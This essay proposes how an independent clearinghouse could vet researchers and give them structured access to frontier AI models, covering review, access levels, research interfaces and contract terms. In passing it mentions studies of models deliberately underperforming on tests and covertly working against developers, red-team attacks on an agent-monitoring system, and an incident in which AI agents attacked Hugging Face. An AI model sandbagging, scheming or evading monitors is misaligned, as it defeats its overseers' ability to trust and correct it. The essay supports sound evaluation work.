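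Institutional rules take little work to apply because one check covers many people. A university can also discipline a researcher, provide secure computers and pay for damage. But a reviewer learns little about a particular project from the university's name, and researchers change jobs. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* refers to issuing credits under a new application "based on the current institution details", which suggests that a researcher who moves may have to apply again. A university may also have its own approval process, which can delay the work after the award.

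Rules based on the proposed project let in freelancers and small non-profits, and they focus reviewers on what the team plans to do. But reviewers need longer to apply them, and a team with a good plan may not follow it.

It seems better to base eligibility on the project and require a host institution only where the project needs one. Someone sending ordinary prompts to a released model could apply alone. An applicant who wanted a helpful-only model would need a host to provide a secure workspace and take responsibility for supervision, but the host wouldn't have to be their employer.

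### The question and the least access that would answer it

The political scientists would next explain what they want to find out, how they plan to do it, and why the public version of the model is not enough. Two reviewers who know the subject would judge the plan. The reviewers should not have to consider whether the research suits the developer. Anthropic's programme, by contrast, supports safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority.

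The developer still knows things that the reviewers don't, such as whether the requested model version exists. It could submit written comments on facts and security, which the applicants could read and answer, but it should have no vote. Even then, a developer that dislikes a study can call it technically impossible or unsafe, and the reviewers will tend to believe this unless the clearinghouse employs engineers who can check the claim.

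Those engineers would also decide how much access the research question requires. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, ranging from black-box access with minimal technical information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, and higher levels when capabilities jump. These levels are meant for testing a model's dangers, so a clearinghouse would need to adapt them to the research question.

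For each kind of access requested, the engineer could ask what result the team would lose without it. The political scientists could measure persuasion with prompts and replies alone, as long as the model was helpful-only and didn't change during the study. Log-probabilities might give them more precise measurements from fewer prompts. They would need activations only if they wanted to know how the model produces persuasive text.

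Giving too little access is also risky. Charnock and colleagues warn of false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous capability. If the team got a filtered version of the model and found little persuasive power, the developer could cite the study as evidence of safety. Applicants have a reason to ask for too much access if a second request means another long wait. A quick procedure for adding access during a project would reduce that incentive.

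### Ethics and security

The volunteers in the persuasion study would need to consent, and the team would have to correct any false claims the model had made to them. A university ethics board can review this part. It may not consider whether the findings would help someone run a disinformation campaign, because under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as research risks. The clearinghouse would therefore have to review the potential for misuse. Anthropic similarly assesses each application to its AI for Science programme for biosecurity risks as well as scoring it. Applicants without an ethics board would need access to a shared one, or the ethics review would exclude the same small organisations.

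The security plan covers who can use the model, on which machines, and what happens if something goes wrong. OpenAI's biology form asks organisations to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who monitors that risk. Organisations must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

A drug company probably has all this already, but three political scientists probably don't, and they shouldn't need a whole department to send prompts. A security officer could accept individual accounts, strong login protection, activity logs and a named person to report incidents. For deeper access, the clearinghouse could provide a secure workspace, which would help poorer institutions more than a longer list of requirements would.

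### Decision, appeal, renewal and withdrawal

The reviewers could approve the project, approve it with less access or stricter conditions, or refuse it. They should give a refused team reasons it can act on, such as a missing security measure. Anthropic's researcher programme, which offers $1,000 of free credit, doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants. This is understandable for an award of that size, since the company says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, but it would be hard to defend in a body that is supposed to be fairer than the developers.

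Fixed review dates make applicants wait longer. Anthropic considers applications on the first Monday of each month. OpenAI reviews them every three months, then takes another four to six weeks to issue credits to successful applicants. A team that just misses an OpenAI review may wait more than four months. A clearinghouse should consider applications as they arrive, at least for models that are about to launch.

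Applicants could appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. For appeals against account suspensions, Harrington and Vermeulen recommend independent reviewers, a fast track for researchers, guaranteed response times and visible outcomes. The same rules would suit refused applications. Under the AI for Science rules, by contrast, Anthropic's judging decisions are "final and binding". An internal appeal should be free and short, because otherwise applicants with university lawyers will get most of the benefit.

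Renewal should depend mostly on whether the team kept to its plan and still needs access. The clearinghouse could ask for a brief report on use and incidents, but it shouldn't ask whether the developer liked the results. OpenAI's research credits expire after a year with no extension, which is awkward for a study that compares successive models.

Access sometimes has to be withdrawn within minutes, for instance if a thief is using a researcher's account. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access at its sole discretion. A clearinghouse could let the developer freeze an account immediately but require it to give evidence within, say, three working days. The clearinghouse would then decide whether to restore access. Without that review, the developer could still veto a study once the results began to look bad.

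### Writing the rules in advance

The political scientists would have more reason to trust a refusal if the developer had set the rule behind it before they applied. Kembery and Reed propose that developers write such rules into Responsible Access Policies. Under such a policy, the developer would test what a model can do under each style of access, such as chat, retraining or downloadable weights, and assess the goals, skills and resources of different groups of users. It would then commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each style of access for each group.

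They suggest setting this out in an "Access Assessment Matrix", with styles of access along one side and groups of users along the other. A clearinghouse might state in one cell that vetted academics can send prompts to a helpful-only model after two favourable reviews, and in another that only government institutes can inspect the weights. It would also record in each cell what would change the decision. For example, if tests showed a new model gave much better help with cyberattacks, the clearinghouse might suspend helpful-only access until it had rechecked everyone's security.

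When the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period in a secure, closely monitored interface. They advise the most caution with irrevocable access, such as downloaded weights.

Kembery and Reed also want precise definitions. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust. The US government hasn't published its criteria, so applicants face the same problem there. For each policy, Kembery and Reed recommend a detailed internal document, a shorter public one and a memo for government. A clearinghouse should probably publish nearly all of the detailed version, since applicants need to know the rules that will decide their case.

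The paper provides the format for a matrix, but someone still has to fill in the cells. Kembery and Reed concede that modelling what malicious users might do will be a significant challenge. Another weakness is that the groups are broad. "Academics" includes both careful and careless teams, so although the matrix can set what a group may apply for, reviewers still have to look at each project. The paper also acknowledges that a policy nobody puts into practice could weaken the demand for legislation without making access any safer.

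### The staff

Much of the work requires people who are expensive and hard to hire. Model engineers would check what access a study needs and whether the developer has supplied it. Reviewers in biology and cybersecurity would judge the projects most open to misuse, though social scientists would be better qualified to judge the persuasion study. Security officers would inspect plans and respond to incidents. Lawyers would handle conflicts of interest, contracts and appeals.

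The clearinghouse would also need a research liaison, who would help applicants with the form and follow up with the developer when the interface broke. If developers had liaisons too, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, each side would have a contact on the other. The clearinghouse's liaison shouldn't vote on applications, because they would have helped write some of them.

Harrington and Vermeulen think experts are too scarce to staff a completely new organisation, and would probably house the work in existing specialised bodies. In the United States they favour the National Science Foundation, which already reviews applications for computing resources. They suggest the AI Office in the EU, with more staff, and also mention the UK's AI Security Institute. This would save years of recruitment. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill for its own tests might hesitate to approve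 a study that annoys them, so the reviewers would need some independence from the rest of the organisation.

### How many reviewers

If the clearinghouse receives 400 applications a year and spends 15 expert hours on each, it needs 6,000 hours a year, or four reviewers with 1,500 productive hours each. The table adds the work that this simple estimate leaves out. All of these figures, including those in the table, are illustrative.

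| Work | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Second review | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra checks on high-risk projects | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Appeals | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Renewals | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Total | | | 10,000 |

The total is 25 hours per application, which requires 6.7 reviewers, so the clearinghouse would hire seven. With three model engineers, two security officers, two lawyers, two administrators and a liaison, it would employ 17 people. At an average of $200,000 each, they would cost $3.4 million a year, excluding computing and secure facilities.

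Seven reviewers could process 420 applications a year. If a new model prompted 100 applications in one month, the reviewers would need almost three months to clear them, even if nobody else applied. Specialists could run out of time sooner. The first review and extra checks for a high-risk biology project take 55 hours, so one biologist could handle about 27 such projects a year. Whatever the workload, the clearinghouse would need a second biologist to give an independent opinion.

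If applications doubled to 800 and the other work grew in proportion, the clearinghouse would need 20,000 hours, or 14 reviewers. With the original seven, 380 applications would still be pending at the end of the first year, and a new applicant would wait about 11 months. After two years the wait would be almost 22 months.

Quick screening could reduce the number of reviewers needed from 14 to nine. If staff spent an hour on each of the 800 applications and found that 300 were incomplete or outside the mandate, reviewing the remaining 500 would take 12,500 hours, for a total of 13,300. Because a famous university's name could sway staff in such a short review, the screening should apply only simple published criteria.

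Free credits for public models need a separate process that takes much less staff time. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for its credits. At 2,000 a month, the four reviewers in the simple estimate would have 15 minutes for each application. A lottery among eligible applicants might be fairer than a judgement made that quickly.

Actual demand could also be much lower, as it was in the EU's platform data scheme. The clearinghouse could start with a small permanent staff and pay outside experts by the case. It would need a long list of experts, though, because many could be unavailable, as happened in the EDMO pilot.

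### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can judge the process from what the clearinghouse publishes, even though applications are confidential. The published criteria should be specific enough for applicants to predict most decisions. Refusal rates are more useful when they come with reasons and are broken down by subject, country and type of organisation. If the clearinghouse refused half of election studies but only a fifth of other projects, it would have to explain why. With 400 applications a year, some of these groups will be very small, so a single year's figures may mean little.

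The clearinghouse should also publish how often developers objected and how often the reviewers agreed with their objections. The share of refusals overturned on appeal is harder to interpret, because a share near zero could mean either that the first decisions were good or that the appeals were a formality.

Awards alone don't show that anyone did any research. Seven of the ten programmes Lavinda examined reported no measure of use or outcomes, and six didn't state how long access lasted. She proposes reporting the share of awards that lead to substantive use, how long this takes, and whether the work is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days.

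The median time to decision is probably the easiest figure to compare between schemes, but it can mislead if it covers only decided cases. If a clearinghouse decides 60 easy applications in 20 days each and leaves 40 difficult ones waiting for six months, its median is still 20 days. The clearinghouse should therefore also publish how many applications are waiting, and for how long.

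## What the research interface must let researchers do

After reviewers approve the political scientists' persuasion study, a developer could give the team the approved access and still ruin the study, for instance by replacing the model halfway through or allowing only a few hundred prompts a day. The clearinghouse therefore has to specify what the research interface does as well as who may use it.

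*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), the GovAI study mentioned in the first section, examines what a "research API" should contain.

### How researchers use models

Bucknall and Trager began by sorting what a researcher can do with a language model into five groups. Sampling means sending prompts automatically and reading the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Inspecting means looking at the model's internals, and modifying means changing them. The fifth group covers supporting material, such as training data, snapshots from earlier in training, and documentation.

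They then checked 66 AI safety papers to see which of these each had used. Thirty of the papers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited those papers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the 66, and 26 of those 37 studied only models their own company had built. Of the 18 academic papers, one studied only its own organisation's models, ten used openly available models, five used an API and two used a mixture. No paper on alignment (making models behave as people want) or interpretability (explaining what happens inside models) relied on an API alone.

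In interviews with 12 researchers, those who test how models behave said they could still do a lot with just prompts and replies, if they could send enough prompts. Interpretability research needed far more access, and one interviewee said that "you'd need everything".

The sample is small and dates from April 2023. Because it started with companies' own publications, it probably overstates how much safety research happens inside companies. Bucknall and Trager also left out social and political science papers, so nothing in their sample closely resembles the persuasion study. Even so, most of the functions they recommend would help with any careful experiment.

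### Output probabilities and sampling settings

Language models write by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Ordinary customers often see only the token it picked.

Suppose the political scientists ask a model for a one-word answer on whether a false claim about polling stations is true. The model gives "no" a probability of 99.9% and "yes" 0.1%. If the team asks 100 times and sees only the text, the chance that every answer is correct is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The team would need roughly 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". If an update raises the probability of "yes" to 0.4%, the model becomes four times as likely to mislead a voter, but 100 replies would still all be correct 67% of the time. If the interface returns probabilities, the team can see the difference with one request to each model.

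This works only if the interface reports the word the team cares about. An interface that shows only the few most likely tokens might list "No", "no" and other variants and leave out "yes". The method also works less well with models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final word depends on reasoning that varies from run to run, so the team would have to average over many runs. For a long persuasive message, no single word would settle the question.

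Researchers also need to control how the model picks tokens. At a "temperature" of zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. Two teams using different settings could get different results from the same model without knowing why.

### Fixed versions, fine-tuning and documentation

If a developer changed its model without notice during the persuasion study, the first 500 volunteers might talk to one version and the next 500 to another. Bucknall and Trager want developers to keep old models available after newer ones come out, so that others can repeat a study and compare the results.

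Researchers need fine-tuning to study how training changes a model. It can also bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers used it. Bucknall and Trager ask for at least supervised fine-tuning, in which the researcher supplies example inputs with the desired outputs. They also want developers to explain how their fine-tuning services work. One interviewee's team suspected that OpenAI's service trained only a small part of the model but couldn't check, so it designed a comparison around that guess.

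A model family is a set of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of safety training. It lets researchers run something close to a controlled experiment. Without such a family, they may not know how the models they are comparing differ. Bucknall and Trager cite a paper that left out a comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 because it was unclear whether the two models differed in anything besides the training under study.

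Documentation of how a model was trained can prevent mistaken explanations of its behaviour. *Mysteries of mode collapse* explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that OpenAI had trained it with human feedback. Several credible sources later said OpenAI had not, and the explanation no longer applied. Researchers would also like to check whether a passage was in the training data, since a model trained on a test may just have memorised the answers.

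Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive documentation only to trusted researchers who promise not to pass it on. They acknowledge that this could limit what those researchers can publish. For example, a team that learned why a model behaved as it did might be unable to publish the explanation.

### Functions that later work adds

Bucknall and Trager left model internals out of their research API because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026 about tests for dangerous capabilities, include internals and several other functions.

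Some proposals would give evaluators helpful-only models and let them turn the surrounding filters on and off. A clearinghouse should request these two kinds of access separately, so that a team can tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model refused. Evaluators could also see how the filters classify each prompt and reply.

Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, help in a similar way. If a model fails a hacking task, the trace may show whether it lacked the skill or didn't try. But a trace may leave out what determined the answer, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a full explanation.

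Activations give evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Researchers can train a "probe", a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers could train a probe without seeing the activations themselves. This would help protect the model's weights, which someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate.

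Researchers who study agents need more than a text interface. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the software around it can considerably change the performance of the same model. Researchers would need to connect their own tools and, to study a commercial agent, know its instructions and settings. The cyberattack team from the first section would also need an isolated network for the agent to attack.

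High rate limits can determine whether a study is possible. If the political scientists had 500 questions about voting and needed 3,000 replies to each, they would send 1.5 million requests. At 60 requests a minute, this would take more than 17 days without a break. At 1,000 a minute, it would take 25 hours.

### What developers have supplied

The evidence on what developers offer comes from different dates, and much of it concerns a few invited evaluators.

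| Function | Latest evidence | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | OpenAI's public API gave the five likeliest tokens. Anthropic's and Google's gave none. | August 2023, Bucknall and Trager |
| Sampling settings | All three public APIs offered basic ones. | August 2023, Bucknall and Trager |
| Fixed versions | Google published retirement dates. Most others offered less. | 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen |
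| Fine-tuning | Developers had allowed it with outsiders' own data. | January 2026, Charnock and colleagues |
| Model families | OpenAI and Anthropic sold related models, including smaller ones. | August 2023, Bucknall and Trager |
| Training data | No developer seemed to have given evaluators more than an outline. | January 2026, Charnock and colleagues |
| No safeguards | METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual ones. | Mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties* |
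| Reasoning traces | Some external evaluators could read them. | January 2026, Charnock and colleagues |
| Activations | No external evaluator had tested white-box methods on a closed model. | January 2026, Charnock and colleagues |

The older entries may well be wrong for late-2026 models, since developers often change these features between models. Higher rate limits and agent tools are harder to summarise because they depend on the customer and the product. A clearinghouse could require developers to complete a dated table like this for every model they contribute. Applicants would then know what they could ask for, unlike the researchers in the EDMO pilot.

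### Three access levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories can meet the Code's requirement of "appropriate" access for external evaluators through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to these standards.

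| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, snapshots from training, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling algorithms, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
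| AL3 | Adds activations, custom training methods and direct access to filters | Adds detailed contents of datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The system prompt in the first row is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives its model.

Charnock and colleagues had to interpret the Code to put helpful-only models in AL1. As they read it, outsiders who monitor a model after release get the version with the fewest safety measures under the Code, along with its reasoning traces. They argue that evaluators need the same access before release and that the security risk is similar. A developer could reply that a leak before launch would do more damage, because nobody would have prepared for what the model can do.

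They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that "best practice" may not always be enough to comply with it. They also relied on public information, so some evaluators may have better access than the levels assume. No developer seems to have offered AL3's time limit yet, since they knew of none that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

For a clearinghouse, the levels are more useful as a list of options than as a ranking. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest choosing different levels for the model, the information and the time. AL1 has the shallowest technical access, but it includes the helpful-only model, which is one of the most dangerous things a thief could get. A team that wants log-probabilities from an ordinary released model needs an AL2 function but may pose much less risk. None of the levels requires the developer to keep a model available after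 the tests.

The Code's provisions are also for evaluators who help developers assess risk. The political scientists couldn't use them to demand access.

### A shared service for studying internals

Researchers in the United States already have a shared service for experiments on model internals, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Its models run on machines at NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the service, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

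*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can read and change the calculations of a model hosted remotely. The researcher writes a short program that specifies where to read or change the calculations. NNsight, the accompanying software, turns this into an "intervention graph", which lists the steps and where each one belongs in the model, and sends it to NDIF. NDIF already has a copy of the model in memory. It runs the model with the researcher's steps inserted and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In one example, three lines of code activate three neurons in a Llama model, which makes it produce "lie" instead of "truth".

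The inserted steps don't permanently change the model, so many researchers can share one copy. By contrast, Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets staff run any code on a model, so each user needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

Even if developers kept nothing secret, most university groups would lack the many specialised processors and the engineering skills needed to run the largest models. NDIF addresses this problem. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied fairly weak models, although much better ones were free to download.

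NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free key and lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds others, including gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and says researchers can have further models loaded on demand. *Remote Execution*, from the documentation for a separate software package called lmprobe, says only users in the US can get access.

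All of these are open models whose weights anyone can download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say they designed the system so that companies could also run it on closed models while keeping the weights secret. That is plausible, since the code is public and a developer could install it on its own servers. But NDIF would need some changes. Users currently download a version of the model that contains its structure without the weights, and a closed developer would probably want to hide the structure too. NDIF also has little reason to limit what researchers save, because they could get the same numbers by downloading the model. A closed developer would have to limit it, perhaps by letting researchers run approved code on the model without seeing the model itself.

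### What the clearinghouse has to run

The models would stay on developers' machines, but the clearinghouse could run a gateway that every request passes through. The clearinghouse would then have its own record of what researchers sent and received, instead of relying on the developer's.

The gateway would check each researcher's identity, allow only the functions that the reviewers approved, and enforce quotas. Quotas share out capacity and limit theft, since a rival can cheaply train a model to imitate a better one by collecting enough of the better model's answers. But a quota that is too low would prevent studies like the one with 1.5 million requests, so the reviewers should base each quota on the research plan.

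The clearinghouse would also need an archive of model versions. It couldn't store the weights, but it could record the version number, settings, system prompt and filters for every study. It could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Developers would promise to keep each version for a fixed period, say three years, and load it when someone needed it. Loading versions on request would cost less than keeping every old model running.

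Someone also has to check that the research model is the one the public uses. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, so even an honest developer may launch something different from what researchers tested. Bucknall and Trager suggest that the research API could either share the commercial API's systems or run separately. A separate service allows stricter security, but the two models can then diverge more easily.

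For a released model, the clearinghouse could open ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify. It would send the same few thousand harmless prompts to the public and research versions, with the same settings, and compare the replies. Identical models can give slightly different answers on different machines, so it should first compare the public version with itself to see how much variation is normal. It should also change the prompts each time so the developer can't learn to recognise them.

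For a helpful-only model, which has no public version, the clearinghouse could check for changes during the study by repeating a set of prompts and by comparing the model's fingerprint at the start and end. But a developer that calculates its own fingerprint could submit one model's fingerprint and run another model. To prevent this, an inspector would need to watch the calculation, or the developer would need hardware that can prove which model it is running.

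### Who may read researchers' logs

A developer can use logs of prompts and replies to spot a thief using a stolen account, but also to learn what a critical study is about to find. The developer could then prepare a rebuttal or fix the few examples in the study without fixing the wider problem. It could even train its next model on the test questions, which would spoil the test for everyone.

Switching off the logs, as the European Commission can require for its own evaluations, would be too risky for a helpful-only model. Automatic filters could instead check prompts without blocking them and alert the clearinghouse to any that fall outside the approved project. A security officer there would read the relevant part of the log and ask the team for an explanation. The developer would see the volume and timing of requests, but would get the text only if the officer found evidence of misuse.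 It could also freeze an account in an emergency. The researchers should be told afterwards who read their logs and why, unless telling them would interfere with an investigation.

The developer's machines still have to process the prompts, so the developer could secretly keep a copy. The clearinghouse would have to rely on contracts and inspections to prevent this. Its own staff could also misuse the logs, especially reviewers who work on similar research, so it should keep them from reading the text.

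The persuasion study poses another problem because its logs would contain the volunteers' political opinions. The team should remove names before anything leaves the university and tell volunteers which people might read their conversations. The clearinghouse should delete the text after a set period but keep the version records so others can still repeat the experiment.

### Matching projects to access

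The minimum access needed to answer a research question depends on the study's design, so reviewers could start with these five examples.

| Project | Least access it needs | What it can do without | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how persuasive an unreleased model is | Prompts and replies from a helpful-only version that stays the same until the last volunteer finishes | Output probabilities, fine-tuning, internals | AL1 |
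| Find out how much a model could help with a cyberattack | Helpful-only version with filters off, reasoning traces, agent tools on an isolated network, high rate limits | Internals, training data | AL1, plus agent tools |
| Check whether updates make false answers about voting more likely | Output probabilities for chosen words, from the current version and archived ones | Helpful-only versions, internals | One function from AL2 |
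| Test whether fine-tuning removes a model's safety training | Fine-tuning on the team's own data, a description of the method, versions from before and after safety training | Activations, full training data | AL2 |
| Detect whether a model hides its abilities during tests | Approved code that reads activations on the developer's machines, basic documentation of the model's structure | Downloaded weights | AL3 |

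## The standard agreement: liability, security and publication

Before a team gets access, the developer, the clearinghouse and the team's university have to sign a contract. If the clearinghouse has agreed on a single template with all the developers in advance, each new team only has to add its project, level of access and dates.

Nobody seems to have published a three-party template of this kind. The closest examples are Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Those evaluators work inside the companies and see far more than most academics would need, but they and the companies argued over many of the same clauses.

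### What the evaluators agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement at this level in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

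Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as grounds for redaction.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right to dispute redactions.

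OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it also presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and Goodfire are research labs that study how models behave and what happens inside them.

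| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, except what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports, minus confidential information |
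| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | "Agreed" access, for a narrower study than METR had proposed | Findings, under OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings for the company and the public |
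| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep" access, with few public details | Findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics thought this fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. The blogger thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of evaluators. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team met. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but it took some of these terms from the evaluators' announcements.

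Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that banks get much bigger teams, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR will probably be able to report more about the parts of Anthropic it had time to examine than about the company as a whole.

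### Who decides what gets published

Publication caused the most disagreement. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after their leaders had publicly promised evaluators independence. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks. The article relies on unnamed sources. Anthropic said the article didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

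The developers' worry is reasonable, because a trade secret can also be the most important part of a finding. If the political scientists discovered that the model is persuasive because its developer trained it on thousands of successful sales calls, both rival developers and voters would want to know.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, show one way to divide the decision about what to publish. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction on employee statements protects OpenAI from careless remarks,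 but it also gives the company control over evidence that nobody wrote down.

Readers still can't check a redaction themselves, so they have to trust the evaluator. This can work if the evaluator has seen both versions, as METR (2025) had when it judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier risk report were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives less reason for trust. METR sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits after they commented. But METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims and contested relatively few redactions. METR also depends on good relations with these companies for future work.

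METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, faced similar pressure when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings but worried while drafting and redacting that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

A formal right to publish isn't enough for researchers who will need the developer's goodwill next year. The clearinghouse can help because it, rather than the developer, decides who gets access next time. The standard agreement should also forbid developers from punishing researchers for their findings. In a September open letter, more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation.

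The template could give the developer 15 working days to mark passages that reveal a listed secret. The clearinghouse would appoint an independent reader to see the full text and rule within ten more. If the reader missed the deadline, the researchers could publish. Instructions for a cyberattack would have to stay unpublished until somebody had ruled, even if the deadline had passed.

The clearinghouse would also address the complaint that developers pick their own examiners. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, but it applies that test itself. Under the template, a developer could object to a named researcher on security or conflict-of-interest grounds, and the clearinghouse would rule on the objection.

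It's too early to judge the new agreements by their results. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had already been reviewing such reports for a year. On 22 October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. That work came before OpenAI's November agreements. Transluce's six-week pilot, announced on 13 November, could not finish before late December, and Apollo's assessment lasts four months.

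### Ten clauses and three signatories

The evaluators' agreements offer compromises for some of the clauses a clearinghouse needs. Other fields have had to solve the rest.

| Clause | Developer wants | Researcher wants | Clearinghouse wants | Compromise in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A fixed list of tests | Room to follow surprises | Quick approval of changes | Apollo tests four agreed claims in two stages |
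| Safe harbour | Freedom to act against misuse | No punishment for honest mistakes | The same promise from every developer | Bug bounty schemes authorise testing within a published scope |
| Confidentiality | A broad definition | A short list of secrets | One definition for all developers | Anthropic names narrow categories |
| Security | Strict duties for everyone | Duties a small team can meet | Duties that rise with the risk | OpenAI provides a secure workplace on site |
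| Incident notice | Immediate notice | A clear definition of an incident | Notice from both sides | OpenAI's biology programme sets a limit of 24 hours |
| Publication | Approval of the text | No interference | A short delay and an independent ruling | METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Ownership of results | Use of the findings | Its own papers, code and test questions | A record of the study | Some university contracts give the company a licence |
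| Indemnity | Full compensation | No personal liability | A limit it can afford | The British state covers art on loan to museums |
| Insurance | High cover | No premium to pay | One policy for all projects | US reactor owners buy insurance and share larger losses |
| Termination | The power to stop at once | Time to finish | Reasons and a review | Pilots run for fixed periods |

### Permission to test, and a safe harbour

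A strict list of permitted tests can stop researchers from pursuing their best discovery. If the political scientists noticed that the model was even better at soliciting donations than at changing votes, they would want to test that too. The template could let researchers run small extra tests with the same access if they told the clearinghouse, and require approval for tests that needed deeper access or created a new danger.

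Researchers also need a promise that the developer won't sue them or suspend their accounts for this work. Hurel and colleagues recommend liability waivers or safe harbour provisions for good-faith research, but don't draft one. An illustrative clause might read:

*The developer authorises the work described in the project plan. It will not sue or suspend researchers who try in good faith to follow that plan, stop when they notice a mistake, and report the mistake within 24 hours.*

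The word "authorises" matters because hacking charges usually depend on access being unauthorised. The clause can't bind a prosecutor, but it would give the researchers a much better defence. The last few words protect the developer, because a researcher who quietly continued after a mistake would no longer be covered. The promise must also remain in force after the contract ends, or a developer could terminate the agreement and then sue.

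### Confidentiality and ownership

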